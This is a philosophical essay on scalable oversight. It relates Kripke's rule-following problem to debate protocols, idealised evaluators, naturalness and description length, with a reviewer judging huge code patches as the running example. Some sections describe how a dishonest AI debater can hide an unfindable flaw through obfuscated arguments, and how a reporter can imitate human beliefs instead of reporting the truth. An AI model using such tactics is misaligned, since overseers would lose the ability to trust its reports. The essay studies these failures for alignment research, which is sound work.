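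The judge still has to decide how the parts combine. In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression. An honest opponent who could challenge only one claim at a time could not correct that impression, because each claim was true. Their remedy was to add a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. This splits the problem into many small judgements, each about a few claims. For a delay in milliseconds, the judge only has to check an addition. For the sixty-year pension plan, she might agree on how much each generation gains and loses, but she would still have to decide whether the gains make up for the losses, which her earlier verdicts did not cover.

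### Flaws that neither side can find

Irving and his colleagues proved in 2018 that if debaters had unlimited computing power, debate could in theory give a judge with limited time correct answers to problems far harder than she could solve herself. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often make what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows it is there.

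They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and proves this with a test that works without finding any. The dishonest debater says that it has none. He picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which one she would have to know where a factor lies, and continuing in this way would amount to finding it. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form.)

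They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is, and if A is false, the first is. He can then defend each claim with two more in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it is true. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know which claim is false, and if he doesn't know, his opponent probably won't either.

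In the physics debates, dishonest arguments were hard to tell apart from honest ones, which were also long and could fail because of one bad step. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. The two sides disagreed very little about any one claim, and the widest gap was 100 percent against 96 percent. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

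They had no remedy and believed the problem might also limit the training version of HCH. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

The reviewer's case depends on the attacker being able to locate any error in the long patch. If the patch contained an error that no system could locate, the attacker could only say that something was wrong somewhere. A bluffing attacker could say the same about a flawless patch, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the complaint whether the patch was flawed.

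### What later theory proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with arguments of this kind. In their version, one AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer down into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each claim is and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains only if it named the right direction, and its gain is proportional to the estimator's error.

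Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and it will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error there is 0.01. The dishonest prover gains very little, because it can't find the flaw either.

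Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average without needing much more computing power than the prover has, provided that each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. The proof in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

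An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors are distributed. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4, no matter how many studies there are.

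A claim that a patch has no flaws is much less stable. If it rests on 100 parts, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, and no two flaws occur together, then the patch is certain to have one. Here ρ is 100. Splitting the claim in two at each step lowers ρ to 2, but the honest prover's guaranteed gain is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With the 31 levels needed for 1.25 billion pairs, the gain is about one part in 4 billion. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that for the game to separate honest provers from dishonest ones, and this takes at least as much computing power as checking every pair.

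Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover can make its case for a program more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single test matters much. Engineers gain confidence in software this way, but it changes the claim. Although a single flaw would disprove the claim that a program has none, a hundred tests can show that the program probably behaves well even if a few of the tests are bad.

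If a correct patch has no stable argument in its favour, the prover loses, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe outcome. But a company that approves whatever wins such debates is then following its own rule, "approve if there is a stable argument for it". Like the length rule, this rule rejects some flawless patches, though far fewer if good arguments are common. No proof about the game can show whether the reviewer's verdicts expressed this rule.

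The theory also takes for granted what Kripke's sceptic questions. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a device that returns a definite yes or no to any question, and it assumes a fixed set of instructions for combining the answers to small questions into the answer to a large one. Together, these determine a correct answer that the debate can reach. For code, the program's purpose largely supplies the instructions, and a developer who grants that the reviewer understands that purpose can use small steps to apply the reviewer's judgement to patches she could never read. For the pension plan, someone would have to write an instruction for weighing benefit against fairness, and no debate about the details will produce one. The evaluator might reply that she could write it herself if she knew more and had longer to think.

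## The answer from ideal conditions: what an improved evaluator would approve

When the reviewer approved the 50,000-line patch, she did not know that line 41,007 uses memory that line 212 has released. If she had known, she would have rejected it. So perhaps the standard should still rest on her approval but exclude her oversights. On this view, an output deserves approval if and only if she would approve it with full information, unlimited time and nobody manipulating her. An idealisation is a particular way of improving the reviewer, and the idealised evaluator is the reviewer as she would be after those improvements. Warren's normal conditions only remove interference such as tiredness, whereas an idealisation also gives her knowledge and abilities she has never had.

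### What she would want if she knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. He calls the procedure for working out a volition a dynamic. It starts from facts about Fred's mind and the world and produces an account of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky warns that a procedure's name doesn't guarantee that it finds what Fred wants, because a procedure that replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded its waving leaves could be given the same name.

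For the boxes, the procedure only has to correct one belief. Yudkowsky asked for much more, because he was describing a target for a superintelligent AI system, which should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The last quoted condition covers desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, the reviewer might be harsher on patches from a colleague she envies, and an improved version of her would withdraw those verdicts.

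Paul Christiano has proposed AI systems that choose whichever action they expect a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he had already tried to state a related goal precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying what is good by describing how to find out, instead of listing good things. Christiano did not think his version was an adequate way to control AI, only that a system pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. For approval, he later suggested a milder idealisation, such as what the overseer would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, because a person who thought for a very long time might become convinced that he was living in a simulation and care less about the real world.

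Idealised approval has two advantages over the reviewer's dispositions. It allows her steady approval of the flawed patch to be a mistake, because she would withdraw it if she knew about the two lines. It also provides, at least in principle, a verdict on the sixty-year pension plan, which is the one the evaluator would give after studying every record and thinking about the young and the old for as long as she liked.

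### What the improvement may change

Kripke considered a version of this answer for addition, in which the speaker has enough extra brain matter to take in enormous numbers and lives long enough to add them. He replied that nobody knows what she would say. She might go insane, or she might start to follow a rule like quus. A description of the improvement in terms of neurons and years leaves out what she means by "plus", so it can't guarantee that she will go on meaning the same thing. A defender can require that the improvement only give her the means to carry out her present intentions. Then she will certainly give the sum, provided that she now intends to add. But the sceptic asked whether she now intends to add, so the account has become circular.

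The reviewer's case has the same structure. If she had a perfect memory and the 119 years needed to compare every pair of lines, she would probably reject the patch. But after several decades of studying it, she might come to admire its odd way of reusing memory and no longer call it a flaw. The company could exclude this by stipulating that she still judges correctly by the standard she has today. The account would then imply that a patch deserves approval if it meets that standard, which is true but doesn't help anyone find out what the standard is.

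In his 1989 survey of the debate, Boghossian thought that Kripke had rejected the appeal to a speaker with a larger brain too quickly. Scientists accept some idealisations and reject others, nobody has a systematic account of which are legitimate, and Kripke had not shown that this one was illegitimate. (Boghossian's own argument against it came later.) Kripke also dismissed ideal conditions in general, remarking that "a little experimentation will reveal the futility of such an effort". Boghossian thought this dismissal needed an argument, and he supplied one.

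His example is Neil, who means horse by "horse" but calls some cows horses on dark nights. A defender of ideal conditions needs a set of circumstances, O, for which this holds:

If Neil is in O and judges that something is a horse, then it is a horse.

O must exclude every possible mistake, and its description must not use words such as "means" or "believes", since the theory has to explain meaning without presupposing it. Boghossian argues that nothing can meet both demands. Daylight and good eyesight are not enough, because people's judgments about what they see depend on everything else they believe. Someone looking straight at a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because he believes that only magpies live nearby. Or he may believe that the Pope is always right and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Almost any sight can lead to almost any belief,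 given the right background beliefs, so O has to exclude an unlimited number of these. To do this without mentioning beliefs, the defender would have to say in purely physical terms which brain states are which beliefs. If he could do that, he would already have a theory of meaning and would not need O.

The same thing can happen to the reviewer. She might see lines 212 and 41,007 side by side on a good morning and still approve them because she wrongly believes that the program doesn't release memory until it closes. Full information would correct her, but having full information means having true beliefs about whatever is relevant, and a description of ideal conditions that meets Boghossian's demand can't use the words "true," "belief" or "relevant."

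How much this matters depends on what the idealisation is for. Boghossian's argument is aimed at people who want to explain meaning without presupposing it. A developer isn't trying to do that, so he can simply say "if the evaluator had true beliefs about when the program releases memory". But he has to decide which of her attitudes are beliefs to correct and which belong to the standard he has to preserve. Her belief about memory is easy to classify. Her conviction that her colleagues should be able to read good code is harder, because it could be a belief about what prevents crashes or something she values for its own sake.

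### Opinions that settle the facts

The British philosopher Crispin Wright offered a way to use ideal conditions without this ambition. He accepts the flat answer to Kripke's sceptic, that the speaker simply meant addition. In a passage Boghossian quotes, he says the real problem is to see how and why that answer can be correct.

Wright starts from what he calls best opinion, the opinion people form when conditions for judging a matter are ideal. Best opinions about shape and colour are both right, but arguably for different reasons. A table is square whatever anyone thinks, and careful observers in good light notice that it is, so best opinion about shape tracks the facts. But it is at least plausible that being red is just looking red to normal observers in good light, in which case best opinion about colour determines the facts. Plato's Socrates raises a similar question when he asks whether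 the gods love pious acts because they are pious or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

A perfect match between opinion and fact doesn't show which of these is going on. Boghossian notes that people are authorities on their own pains, yet nobody concludes that a pain consists in the judgement that one has it. Wright therefore set several tests for a formula of the form "if conditions C hold, then the person judges that P if and only if P". Best opinion determines the facts only if the formula passes them all:

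- Anyone who understands the formula can see that it is true without gathering evidence.
- The conditions are substantive. They say something definite about the judge and her situation, and not merely "whatever it takes to get it right".
- Whether the conditions hold does not depend on the facts that the opinions are to determine.
- Nothing explains the match better than the idea that the opinions determine the facts.

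Requiring the conditions to be substantive rules out the circular option in Kripke's dilemma. If C were "whatever it takes to get it right", the formula would be true of shape, colour, arithmetic and everything else, so it could not pick out the cases where opinion has this special role.

Wright applied the idea to intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to explain how people can know without effort what they intend or mean, although these states have no special feel and have to fit what people do in situations they have not yet considered. On his account, a person's sincere opinion about what she meant stands unless something counts against it, such as evidence of self-deception, and this opinion is part of what makes it true that she meant it. When the reviewer sincerely says, "I was approving code without flaws, not code in which I could find none,"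 her saying so helps make the merit rule the one she meant.

This account is attractive and fits how people treat one another. If a colleague asked the reviewer what she had been looking for all year, he would treat her answer as settling the matter, not as a guess about a hidden state. But the sceptic will ask, as he did about "flaw", what gives her answer its meaning. If another best opinion does, he can ask the same question about that opinion. If something else does, it could presumably have fixed what she meant by "flaw" in the first place. This objection is powerful against a theory of all meaning, but weaker against a developer who takes her present words at face value and uses them to interpret her past verdicts.

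Wright (2012) distinguishes how a person can tell which rule she has been following from how she can tell what the rule she grasps requires of her now. The developer's best opinion about her intentions may answer the first question by establishing that she cared about flaws, but her trouble is with the second. She can say in good faith that she always meant to approve good plans, and this leaves open whether a pension plan that favours benefit over fairness is a good one. To settle that by best opinion, she has to go back to full information, unlimited time and no manipulation, and those conditions have to pass Wright's tests.

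The condition "no manipulation" has trouble passing Wright's tests. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He now thinks it would brainwash him, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes. Defining manipulation as influence that would have worked whatever its content, as a drug would, seems too broad, because it would cover people's attachment to their home town. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few would call that manipulation. It seems that classifying the novel requires knowing whether altruism is part of the reader's real standard. The condition then depends on the fact it was meant to help determine, which Wright's third test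 forbids.

### Objections to ideal advisers

Philosophers used something like the idealised evaluator in theories of value long before chatbots existed. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of herself would want for her. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single mind could be informed in the way these theories require.

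Sobel argued that an adviser choosing between two lives has to know what each is like from the inside, which she can't learn from a written description. But some lives can't be experienced from the inside by anyone who knows the alternatives. A well-travelled adviser, for example, can't experience daily life as a woman does who grew up in a strict religious community and never seriously imagined leaving it. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but to compare them at the end she would have to remember them all, and she would then see each from a point of view that nobody living it had. Rosati added that how a life strikes someone depends on her character. An adviser with every temperament needed to appreciate every life would be a very strange person, and it isn't clear why her preferences should have authority over an ordinary person.

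This objection hardly applies to the memory flaw, which the reviewer can understand without living anybody's life. It has some force for the pension plan, whose evaluator would have to compare being poor at eighty with paying high contributions at thirty, in a society that does not exist yet. But the objection is to full information, and an evaluator can become better informed without being fully informed. She would learn more about pensioners and young parents by spending a month talking with them, even though she doesn't have every temperament herself.

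Peter Railton's version of the theory helps with Rosati's worry about authority. He asks what the improved person would want her actual self to pursue, rather than what she would want for her improved self. A reviewer with perfect memory would not need comments or sensible variable names, so if the company asked what code she would like to work with, she might choose code that nobody else could maintain. If it asked what code the present staff should work with, she would probably want it to have comments.

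But the improved evaluator may be too distant from the actual one for this to help. Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" recommends a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines in enormously complex patterns. He can explain its appeal only by saying that it is kind of like happiness, and his short answer to whether it is conscious is no. He says that choosing the alternative, a field of happy puppies, would be a terrible mistake. The human Joe can't tell whether his adviser has seen something precious or lost his judgment.

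In 2005, David Enoch raised a simpler objection. He asked why anyone who thinks that attitudes determine value should want to idealise them. Idealising the judge makes sense when the question is what time it is, because the time doesn't depend on her, and a working watch and good eyesight make her better placed to find it out. But if things are good only because of someone's attitudes, an informed attitude can't be closer to the truth than an uninformed one, so preferring it seems arbitrary.

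A defender can reply that information serves aims the person already has. One of Carlsmith's examples is Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot made by mischievous aliens. Telling him changes what he will do without imposing a new value on him. Likewise, the reviewer already wants programs that don't crash, so telling her about line 212 needs no further justification. But Carlsmith lists eight cases in which people find idealisation attractive, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only one that fits this pattern. The others involve things like imagining consequences more vividly, calming down, or dropping a desire one is ashamed of. The defender still has to explain why the reviewer's verdict after an hour of calm should count for more than the one she gives while angry about bad code. If the answer is that calm people judge better, Enoch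 will ask what they are better at detecting.

Carlsmith suggests another defence of full information: a person who has it isn't missing anything she could learn from the world. He is sympathetic to this but doubts that it helps much. If a person can't learn what to want for its own sake from ordinary knowledge of the world, she can't learn it from complete knowledge either. She will still have to resolve the conflicts among her own values, and how she does so may depend on what she learned first.

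### More knowledge first or more reflection first

Suppose the company needs a new version of its program and an AI system offers two flawless patches, both far too long for the reviewer to check. Her colleagues can read and change the plain patch. The opaque patch works equally well today, but no human can follow it, so AI systems will have to maintain it. She has always approved short patches without flaws, and all of them were readable. Her verdicts therefore don't show whether she values readable code for its own sake or because it is easier to keep working.

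The company wants to know which patch an improved reviewer would approve, and it considers two improvements. One is to tell her that programs like the opaque one break down twice a year and programs like the plain one ten times. The other is to let her think for as long as she likes about why she has always wanted readable code. Two versions of her get both improvements, but in opposite orders.

If she gains the knowledge first, she is struck by the eight extra breakdowns. When she then reflects, she concludes that readability was a means to reliable programs, and she approves the opaque patch. If she reflects first, she remembers why she became an engineer and concludes that people should understand the systems they depend on. When she then learns about the breakdowns, she regrets them but accepts them for the sake of something she cares about, and she approves the plain patch.

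A small model shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives to readability for its own sake. She prefers the plain patch if w is above 0.5 and the opaque one if it is below. Learning about the breakdowns lowers w by 0.2, or to 0 if w was below 0.2. Reflection raises w to 1 if it is above 0.5 and lowers it to 0 if it is below.

| Weight at the start | Knowledge, then reflection | Reflection, then knowledge |
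|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1, then 0: opaque patch | 0, then 0: opaque patch |
| 0.6 | 0.4, then 0: opaque patch | 1, then 0.8: plain patch |
| 0.9 | 0.7, then 1: plain patch | 1, then 0.8: plain patch |

In the middle row, the same woman, with the same facts and the same time to think, approves different patches. Carlsmith thinks idealisations may depend on order in this way, as people's values often do in real life. For example, a man's values might be shaped by meeting someone who loves the Stoics, moving to Delaware with her, reading Seneca and making friends with libertarians.

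Reflecting without the facts can go badly, so it is often good advice to learn them first. But how much the number of breakdowns impresses her depends on what she already thinks matters. It might be equally sensible to advise her to work out what she cares about before she sees a persuasive statistic.

### If the improved reviewers disagree

In the model, such disagreements don't disappear with further idealisation, though a defender of ideal conditions may hope they would. Another round of reflection leaves one reviewer at 0 and moves the other from 0.8 to 1, which takes them further apart. But order only matters for starting weights between 0.5 and 0.7, so most reviewers would reach the same verdict either way. (The exact range means nothing, since it comes from the made-up numbers.) There is hardly any evidence on how often real people's improved selves would converge, because nobody has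 ever observed a fully informed person.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for cases where extrapolation gives no clear answer. He used the term "spread" for unpredictability in a person's extrapolated volition, and he wanted the system to act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. In a reflective equilibrium, a person's general principles fit with their judgements about particular cases.

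We also need to know why improved reviewers converge before their agreement can reassure us. Nearly all of them would reject the patch with the memory flaw because it crashes, so their agreement tracks a fact about the program. If they all agreed about readable code, they might be responding to something in the reviewer's present values, or they might have come across the same seductive idea. Carlsmith worries about an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it, and is still in some sense wrong. If idealised approval is always correct by definition, this outcome cannot count as a failure.

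A more modest reply is to accept that some questions have several correct answers. Baldness has no exact boundary, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that however much his remotely plausible idealised selves differ, none of them wants to spend its resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. The company could approve a patch if every reasonable idealisation of the reviewer approves it, reject it if every one rejects it, and treat the rest as open. It would reject the patch with the memory flaw and regard both the plain and opaque patches as acceptable.

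This seems right about the two patches, but it leaves some outputs without a verdict, and an extension of approval is supposed to assign one to every output. Someone has to decide what the AI system does in those cases. Yudkowsky wanted a young system to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He also wanted distant and uncertain extrapolations to count for more as reasons against an action than as reasons for one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's far-off improved selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A company could follow the same policy and refuse an irreversible patch if evaluators would object to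 it under even some reasonable idealisations.

Anyone using this approach would still have to decide which idealisations are reasonable. They can exclude head injuries and brainwashing without much argument, but the egoist novel and a century of solitude are harder cases. If they admit too few idealisations, they have in effect chosen the verdict, and if they admit too many, the idealisations will agree about almost nothing.

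The remaining reply lets the reviewer choose the idealisation. Yudkowsky's formula uses a volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and on this approach the right idealisation is the one she would endorse by her present values. She would refuse brainwashing and welcome more facts about memory, so her own values exclude the worst cases.

Carlsmith finds several difficulties with letting the evaluator's present opinion fix the procedure. She may have no view about whether to gain knowledge before reflecting, or her view may change with her mood. She also couldn't be wrong about the procedure, although people do make mistakes of this kind. For example, someone might happily endorse a method of reflection that locks in his current prejudices before he has learned anything. Appealing to what he would endorse if he were better informed introduces another idealisation, which itself has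 to be chosen.

Asking the improved reviewers which procedure was best doesn't help either, because each will endorse the one that produced her. The reviewer who approves the opaque patch will say that learning the facts first kept her from mistaking a habit for a value, and the one who approves the plain patch will say that reflecting first kept her from basing her values on a statistic. Carlsmith observes that this kind of endorsement comes too easily to prove anything, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could also believe that the process had shown him the truth.

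In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggested going in "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The reviewer would approve a small improvement, the slightly improved reviewer would approve another, and so on. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable process to defer to. The process makes brainwashing much less likely, because she would never agree to it. But it doesn't select one of the two patches. At a weight of 0.6 she could sensibly agree to begin with either an afternoon of reading or an afternoon of thinking, and she would consent to every later step on either path. Christiano himself said that no idealisation is a free lunch and that even the apparently simple steps depend on values.

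Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealised selves are advisers with no final authority. Where the reviewer already has a definite standard, as she does for memory flaws, a better-informed version of her is an excellent source of evidence about what that standard requires. The standard was there before the improvement, so it doesn't consist in what she would say afterwards. Where she has no settled standard, each way of improving her would give her one, and she has to choose whether to adopt it. (A philosopher who believes in truths about value that do not depend on any evaluator could say that one of the two improved reviewers is simply mistaken.)

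The company may therefore do better to describe both lines of thought to the actual reviewer than to predict where either would lead her. Yudkowsky similarly advised people who want to help a friend not to extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and to accept the friend's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. But the reviewer can't hear arguments about every long patch, and a system trained on her verdicts will extend them in some direction without waiting for her. It might be enough if one direction continued those verdicts more naturally than the others, whatever she would come to think of it.

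## The answer from simplicity and naturalness

Most people's first reaction to quus is that it is a silly rule. It treats numbers below 57 differently from larger ones, and nothing the speaker has done suggests that she cared about 57. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) argued that this naive reaction is the correct answer to Kripke's sceptic. Someone who "quadds" starts doing something different when the numbers get big, while someone who adds goes on as before. The speaker had no intention of doing different things in different cases, so she intended to add.

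The sceptic will say that this begs the question, because for someone who has always quadded, answering 5 is going on as before. Lewis therefore needed a theory on which acts of adding really are alike in a way that acts of quadding aren't, and he based it on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties. The members of any collection share some property, if only that of belonging to the collection, but only some properties mark real similarities. Having unit charge and being spherical are perfectly natural, green is less natural, and grue is less natural still. The distinction applies to objects too. A cat called Bruce is a better candidate for what a name refers to than the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Quadding is less natural than adding, though adding isn't perfectly natural either. It is "worse by a disjunction", because it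 is one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers.

Naturalness then helps to settle what people mean. An interpretation of a person assigns contents to her words and thoughts. It has to fit what she does and what she has seen, but many interpretations fit equally well. Lewis says that, other things being equal, the correct one has the most natural contents. A person can still mean quus, but only if there is some positive sign of it. Lewis imagines someone who decides to tease philosophers by quadding from now on and explicitly tells himself so. This decision fits badly with the hypothesis that he intends to add. Without such a sign, a speaker means addition "by default". So it doesn't matter that the sceptic can find nothing in the speaker's mind that singles out addition.

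This answer handles several cases that defeated the dispositional answer. Lewis doesn't need the speaker to have any disposition to add enormous numbers, and he allows that she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems are too hard. The man who calls beeches "elms" on clear, sober days can still mean elm, because "elm or beech" is disjunctive and so less natural, and Lewis lets naturalness and fit be traded off against each other to some extent. The length rule, which approves flawless patches only up to 500 lines, is a worse interpretation than the merit rule, much as quus is a worse interpretation than addition, because nothing the reviewer did or thought showed a special concern with the number 500.

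### Evidence of meaning and what meaning consists in

Kripke had rejected an appeal to simplicity a year earlier. He thought simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact that the hypotheses are about. A detective who finds one set of footprints can sensibly prefer the hypothesis of one burglar to that of three who shared a pair of boots, because some definite number of people broke in. Kripke's sceptic says that there is no definite function the speaker meant. If the sceptic is right, the hypothesis that she meant addition can be simpler than its rivals without being any truer.

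Lewis compares meaning with laws of nature. On his theory, the laws are the regularities that belong to whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with information. Belonging to that description is all that being a law amounts to, so simplicity isn't a sign of some further, hidden quality. Similarly, meaning addition consists partly in addition's being the more natural candidate. Kripke's objection to simplicity as evidence doesn't apply here, because Lewis is answering the constitutive question and doesn't use naturalness as a clue.

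The drawback is that naturalness can't depend on us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the notion hold that if one property is more natural than another, it would still be so if human interests had been very different or intelligent life had never existed. This is easier to believe about electric charge than about being a flaw.

Boghossian doubts that the answer applies even to Kripke's own example. Electrons resemble one another, but it is unclear what it would mean for a function on numbers to be natural in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as seeing "no obvious notion of naturalness that will cover both". A defender could reply that length of definition covers both, since quus and grue have longer definitions than addition and green.

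Which rule is simpler depends on which words one starts with. Suppose a community had a word for quus and another for "quas", a function that gives 5 when both numbers are less than 57 and their sum otherwise. Its members would define addition as "x quus y if both numbers are less than 57, and x quas y otherwise", and they would call it worse by a disjunction. Lewis would reply that basic vocabulary should refer only to perfectly natural properties, which physicists discover. But physicists have no experiment that tests whether quas is perfectly natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* warns that even with an agreed vocabulary, the ranking may change depending on which ways of combining words are allowed.

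Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's proposal can't meet the normativity condition, even if it meets the extensionality condition. On one reading of the normativity condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia connects with her work, whatever fixes the speaker's meaning must also justify her answers in a way that is available to her. A speaker who says 125 has probably never thought about naturalness. Lewis could reply that naturalness only has to settle what she meant. If she meant addition, 5 is a mistake, and her wish to go on using "plus" as before gives her a reason to say 125. Whether this reply is enough depends on how strict the normativity condition should be.

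Wright objects that a speaker knows at once that 125 fits what she means by "plus", without working out the best explanation of her past sums. But her meaning could depend on a comparison between functions without her having to make it, because people can know a fact without knowing what it consists in, as children do when they recognise water. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns authority. People normally accept a speaker's word about what she means, but not about the structure of the world, and on Lewis's view her meaning depends on that structure. Lewis might answer that naturalness also fixes the content of her present thought "I meant addition", so the thought can hardly be false. This would protect her authority over that thought, but it wouldn't help her decide whether "a good plan" covers a pension plan unlike any she has seen.

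### Description length and the choice of language

AI researchers have a more exact version of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A developer can turn this into prior odds by giving each rule a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight.

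Suppose the merit rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the length rule's 500-line clause adds 20 more. The merit rule then starts with odds of 2^20, or about a million to one, over the length rule. The reviewer's verdicts on short patches can't change these odds, so the reason to favour the merit rule seems to come from description length.

But L depends on the programming language. In a second language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the length rule, and any other description could be a 1 followed by a description in the first language. This language can express everything the first one can, but the length rule now takes 1 bit and the merit rule takes 1,001, so the odds are 2^1,000 to one in favour of the length rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same construction to show how much depends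 on the language, and they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but this amount can be as large as you like.

In most of science the choice of language has little lasting effect, because evidence eventually outweighs it. If the reviewer could reliably judge flawless long patches, with a 1 percent chance of clicking the wrong button, each approval would favour the merit rule by 99 to 1. After 151 approvals, the merit rule would be ahead even in the second language. But she can't judge long patches, so for the rules that matter most here, the evidence never changes the initial ranking set by the choice of language.

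Lewis met the same difficulty in his theory of laws. Even a complex theory becomes very short if someone invents a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, because the theory is then just "everything is F". Lewis ruled out such vocabulary, and a programmer would similarly call the second language rigged. She would be right, but her reason would presumably be that flaws should have their own word and flaws-in-short-patches shouldn't. Naturalness was supposed to explain that judgement, so description length can't replace naturalness.

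### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis might explain it. A box of gas contains more molecules than anyone could list, but almost nothing elsewhere in the room depends on more than a few facts about the gas, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that human concepts largely correspond to such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems would arrive at roughly the same ones. Learners with rigged languages would then be rare, because their concepts would leave out what matters at a distance or waste effort on what doesn't. A system that has processed enough code would form something like our concept of a memory error, since such errors explain crashes, corrupted data and break-ins.

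Wentworth's claim is about what learners do, and it could turn out to be false. Lewis denied that his own claim was of this kind. He thought that naturalness is part of what it takes for a thought to be about a property at all, so it is no coincidence that people's thoughts are about fairly natural properties. A developer needs both claims, because what the reviewer meant doesn't settle what the system learned.

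Even if the hypothesis is true, the system may form too many good concepts. A patch's fate depends heavily on what the reviewer will object to, so a system trained on her verdicts has as much reason to form a concept of her opinions as a concept of flaws.

### When both rivals are natural

Unlike quus, the appearance rule ("approve if the reviewer would find no flaw") has no cutoff. It treats a patch of 50,000 lines exactly as it treats one of 300, so a person who follows it goes on in the same way as before. The appeal to naturalness therefore works better against quus-like rules, which nobody was worried about, than against the appearance rule, which is the rival that matters.

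A defender can point out that "no flaw" is shorter than "no flaw that she would find", since the longer phrase also needs a description of the reviewer. This is a fair argument about what she meant. But a system that predicts her verdicts doesn't have to build the appearance rule from the merit rule. It may be able to build it from the layout of the code, the tone of the summary and the list of tests.

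Christiano, Cotra and Xu faced this question with two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out, and the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They considered penalising complicated reporters, hoping that translating would be simpler than imitating all of a person's reasoning. But they feared that the translator might be the more complicated of the two, because it needs a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. This mapping grows as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed and alien, while a person's way of drawing conclusions from a video stays equally complicated.

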